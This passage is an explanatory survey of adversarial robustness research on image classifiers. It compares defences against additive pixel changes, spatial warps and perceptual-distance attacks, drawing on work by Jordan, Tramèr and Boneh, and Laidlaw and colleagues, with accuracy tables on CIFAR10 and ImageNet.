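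The network trained on both even beat the network trained only on additive attacks when tested against additive attacks. But it trained for three times as many passes through the data and with softened labels, so the warps may not explain the improvement. A faster version, which used only one attack step during training, reached a still higher 64.0% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. Its accuracy fell to 52.7% under 100 steps, so the 20-step test had missed many adversarial images.

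Adversarial training on additive pixel changes protects less well against larger warps. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, let points move up to 1.6 pixels, with a penalty on jagged movement. A CIFAR10 network trained on additive changes of up to 8/255 kept only 14.0% accuracy, compared with 1.8% for an undefended one. The studies used different networks, but the difference is in the direction one would expect. At a soft edge where brightness rises by 0.1 per pixel, moving a point 0.3 pixel changes a value by 0.03, just within the 8/255 limit. Moving it 1.6 pixels changes the value by 0.16 if the slope continues that far, about five times the limit.

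Jordan and colleagues conclude that networks resist only the classes of change they were trained on. This is nearly true of their warp-trained network, which kept 23.9% accuracy against warps but 0.4% against additive changes. The conclusion is too strong for networks trained on additive changes, because Zhang and Wang found that such training partially protects against small warps.

### Combining changes at equal distortion

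An attacker can also combine additive changes with warps. Jordan and colleagues prove that the combination can produce images that neither attack could make alone, provided the photograph has both flat areas, which suit additive changes, and high-contrast areas, which suit warps.

They then tested whether the combined attack is more visible. The table shows the accuracy of a network trained on this attack and the average LPIPS distance of the attacked images from the originals.

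| Additive budget | Largest displacement | Accuracy | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | none | 36.1% | 0.0028 |
| none | 1.6 pixels | 24.3% | 0.0050 |
| 4/255 | 0.8 pixel | 28.2% | 0.0027 |
| 8/255 | 0.4 pixel | 22.8% | 0.0026 |
| 8/255 | 1.6 pixels | 9.7% | 0.0041 |

Adding a warp of up to 0.4 pixel to the additive attack lowered accuracy from 36.1% to 22.8%. Distortion, as measured by LPIPS, also fell slightly, even though the attack was allowed to change the image more. This is probably because the attack stops changing the image once the classifier errs, and it causes an error sooner when it can use both kinds of change.

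In another test, Jordan and colleagues minimised LPIPS directly and required every attack to succeed. Adding a warp reduced the LPIPS distance by about a third. The SSIM results matched this pattern in both tests, but the study did not use human viewers. The result is consistent with Laidlaw and Feizi's findings for colour changes.

### Why it is hard to resist both

A single network cannot always resist both additive changes and warps as well as two separate networks that each resist one. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, using a simplified setting with two possible labels.

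Suppose the picture has one strong pixel and 10,000 weak ones. The strong pixel averages +1 for one label and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each weak pixel averages +0.02 or −0.02, with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier can use the sign of the strong pixel or the sign of the weak pixels' sum, and either method is right 97.7% of the time.

An additive attack that changes each value by 0.04 hardly affects the strong pixel, but it changes the weak pixels' average from +0.02 to −0.02, so a classifier that adds them up is right only 2.3% of the time. Shifting the picture by up to three pixels each way leaves the sum of the weak pixels almost unchanged but can move the strong pixel to any of 49 positions. To resist the additive attack, a classifier has to rely on the strong pixel, which it has to ignore to resist the shift.

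Tramèr and Boneh show that the error rate, averaged over the two attacks, can't fall much below 50% for any classifier. The lower limit gets closer to 50% as the number of positions the strong pixel can move to increases. They don't claim that this limit applies to real photographs, which are far more complicated.

In their experiments, the conflict was much milder. For each training image, they computed an additive attack and a rotation with a shift, then trained on whichever gave the higher loss. The additive budget was 4/255, and the images were rotated by up to 30° and shifted by up to 3 pixels. They counted a CIFAR10 image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under each attack separately.

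By this standard, a network trained only on additive changes classified 8.7% of images correctly, and one trained only on rotations classified none correctly. Training on both raised the figure to 65.7%. Without any conflict between the two, it could have reached 71.0%, the accuracy of the additively trained network against additive attacks. On MNIST, the same method reached 83.8%, compared with a possible 91.4%.

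Those networks had not trained on mixtures of the two changes. Tramèr and Boneh built an attack that splits one budget between them, for example by combining a rotation of up to 15° and a shift of up to 1.5 pixels with an additive change of 2/255. Trying different splits lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing two additive attacks with different norms lowered CIFAR10 accuracy much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

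Training on several attacks can also make a network look more robust than it is. On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on L∞, L1 and L2 attacks together. It learned to ignore pixel values below about 0.3, which blocks L∞ attacks with that budget. An L1 or L2 attack can push a few pixels past the threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so PGD has nothing to follow toward those changes. Attacks that don't need a gradient cut accuracy to about 50%.

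### Making the network less sensitive to movement

A network can learn to resist warps without training on warped images. *Improving Resistance to Adversarial Deformations by Regularizing Gradients* adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

L(x, y) + λ · ‖∇_τ L‖₂².

The gradient ∇_τ L measures how fast the loss changes as each point starts to move. To first order, a warp changes the loss by at most the size of this gradient times the size of the displacement field, so a network with a small gradient should withstand small warps. As in ADef, the gradient is large mainly at edges, so the penalty acts mostly there.

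The table shows accuracy on CIFAR10 for a ResNet-18 under three ways of computing the warp. The gradient-free attack uses an evolutionary search.

| Training | Unaltered | 20 gradient steps | stAdv | Gradient-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.0% | 7.2% | 14.9% | 5.8% |
| Additive changes, 8/255 | 80.7% | 61.3% | 42.1% | 35.7% |
| Warps from gradient steps | 83.7% | 67.9% | 50.3% | 55.7% |
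| Penalty, λ = 700 | 80.4% | 59.6% | 66.9% | 57.9% |
| Penalty, λ = 400, and warps | 82.8% | 68.9% | 76.3% | 64.7% |

The additively trained network looks fairly safe when tested only with gradient steps, but it does much worse against the other two attacks. Training on warps has a similar weakness. The training warps came from gradient steps, and the network resists warps made that way better than those from other methods. In practice, a network trains only on the part of S(x) that its training attack finds. The penalty doesn't depend on any particular attack, which may be why it helped most against stAdv and the gradient-free search.

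### Training within a perceptual distance

Adversarial training takes longer with each kind of change it covers, and attackers can invent others. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) instead proposes perceptual adversarial training (PAT), in which S(x) contains every image within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original.

LPIPS depends on a neural network's features, so an attacker can't return an image to the allowed set by clipping pixel values. Their main attack uses a penalty that starts only at the limit:

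maximise M(x′) − λ · max(0, LPIPS(x, x′) − ε).

M is the classifier's highest score for any wrong class minus its score for the correct class. The attack adjusts λ until it finds a successful image within the limit. For training, Laidlaw and colleagues use a faster version that skips this search and sometimes exceeds the limit slightly.

They tested PAT on 100 ImageNet categories against five attacks not used in training. Three of these are in the table, and the other two were an L2 attack and one that alters JPEG's wave patterns. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network withstood all five attacks on it.

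| Trained on | Unaltered | L∞ | stAdv | ReColorAdv | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| stAdv | 77.1% | 2.6% | 65.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| ReColorAdv | 90.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| LPIPS (PAT) | 72.6% | 45.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

Networks trained on a single attack resisted that attack best, but PAT had by far the highest accuracy against all five. It also had the lowest accuracy on unaltered images, on which an ordinary network reached 89.1%. On CIFAR10, one version of PAT was even more accurate against stAdv than stAdv training was, at 64.5% to 53.9%, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 71.6%, compared with 86.2% for stAdv training.

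PAT did not train on these attacks, but the set of perturbed images it trained against probably included many of the images they produce. Laidlaw and colleagues found that nearly all the images vulnerable to L2 attacks or stAdv were also vulnerable to their LPIPS attack. The different attacks produced images at similar LPIPS distances from the originals. An L∞ set would need a very large bound to include the same warps, because warping a sharp edge greatly changes the pixel values near it.

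This approach works only as well as LPIPS predicts what people see. Laidlaw and colleagues showed online workers an original and an altered image for one second each, separated by a quarter-second blank, and asked whether they were the same. Workers wrongly called only 4.1% of identical pairs different. Across seven attacks at three strengths, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference. The test included images from the researchers' own LPIPS attacks, which makes it more convincing than one using only attacks that ignore LPIPS.

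However, PAT did badly against the strongest attack on its own set, the LPIPS attack, which reduced the best network's accuracy to 2.4% on the ImageNet categories and 9.8% on CIFAR10. The network's 32.5% accuracy against five attacks therefore doesn't mean that it withstands every change of similar visibility.

S(x) can also be learned from examples. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, trains networks on learned models of natural variation instead of additive noise within a norm limit. Researchers are still looking for defences against mixed attacks. *TaFD* (2026), for example, separates an image's frequencies. Nan and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that adversarial training remains less effective against unseen attacks and requires retraining for each new type. This is partly why they chose to purify images instead.
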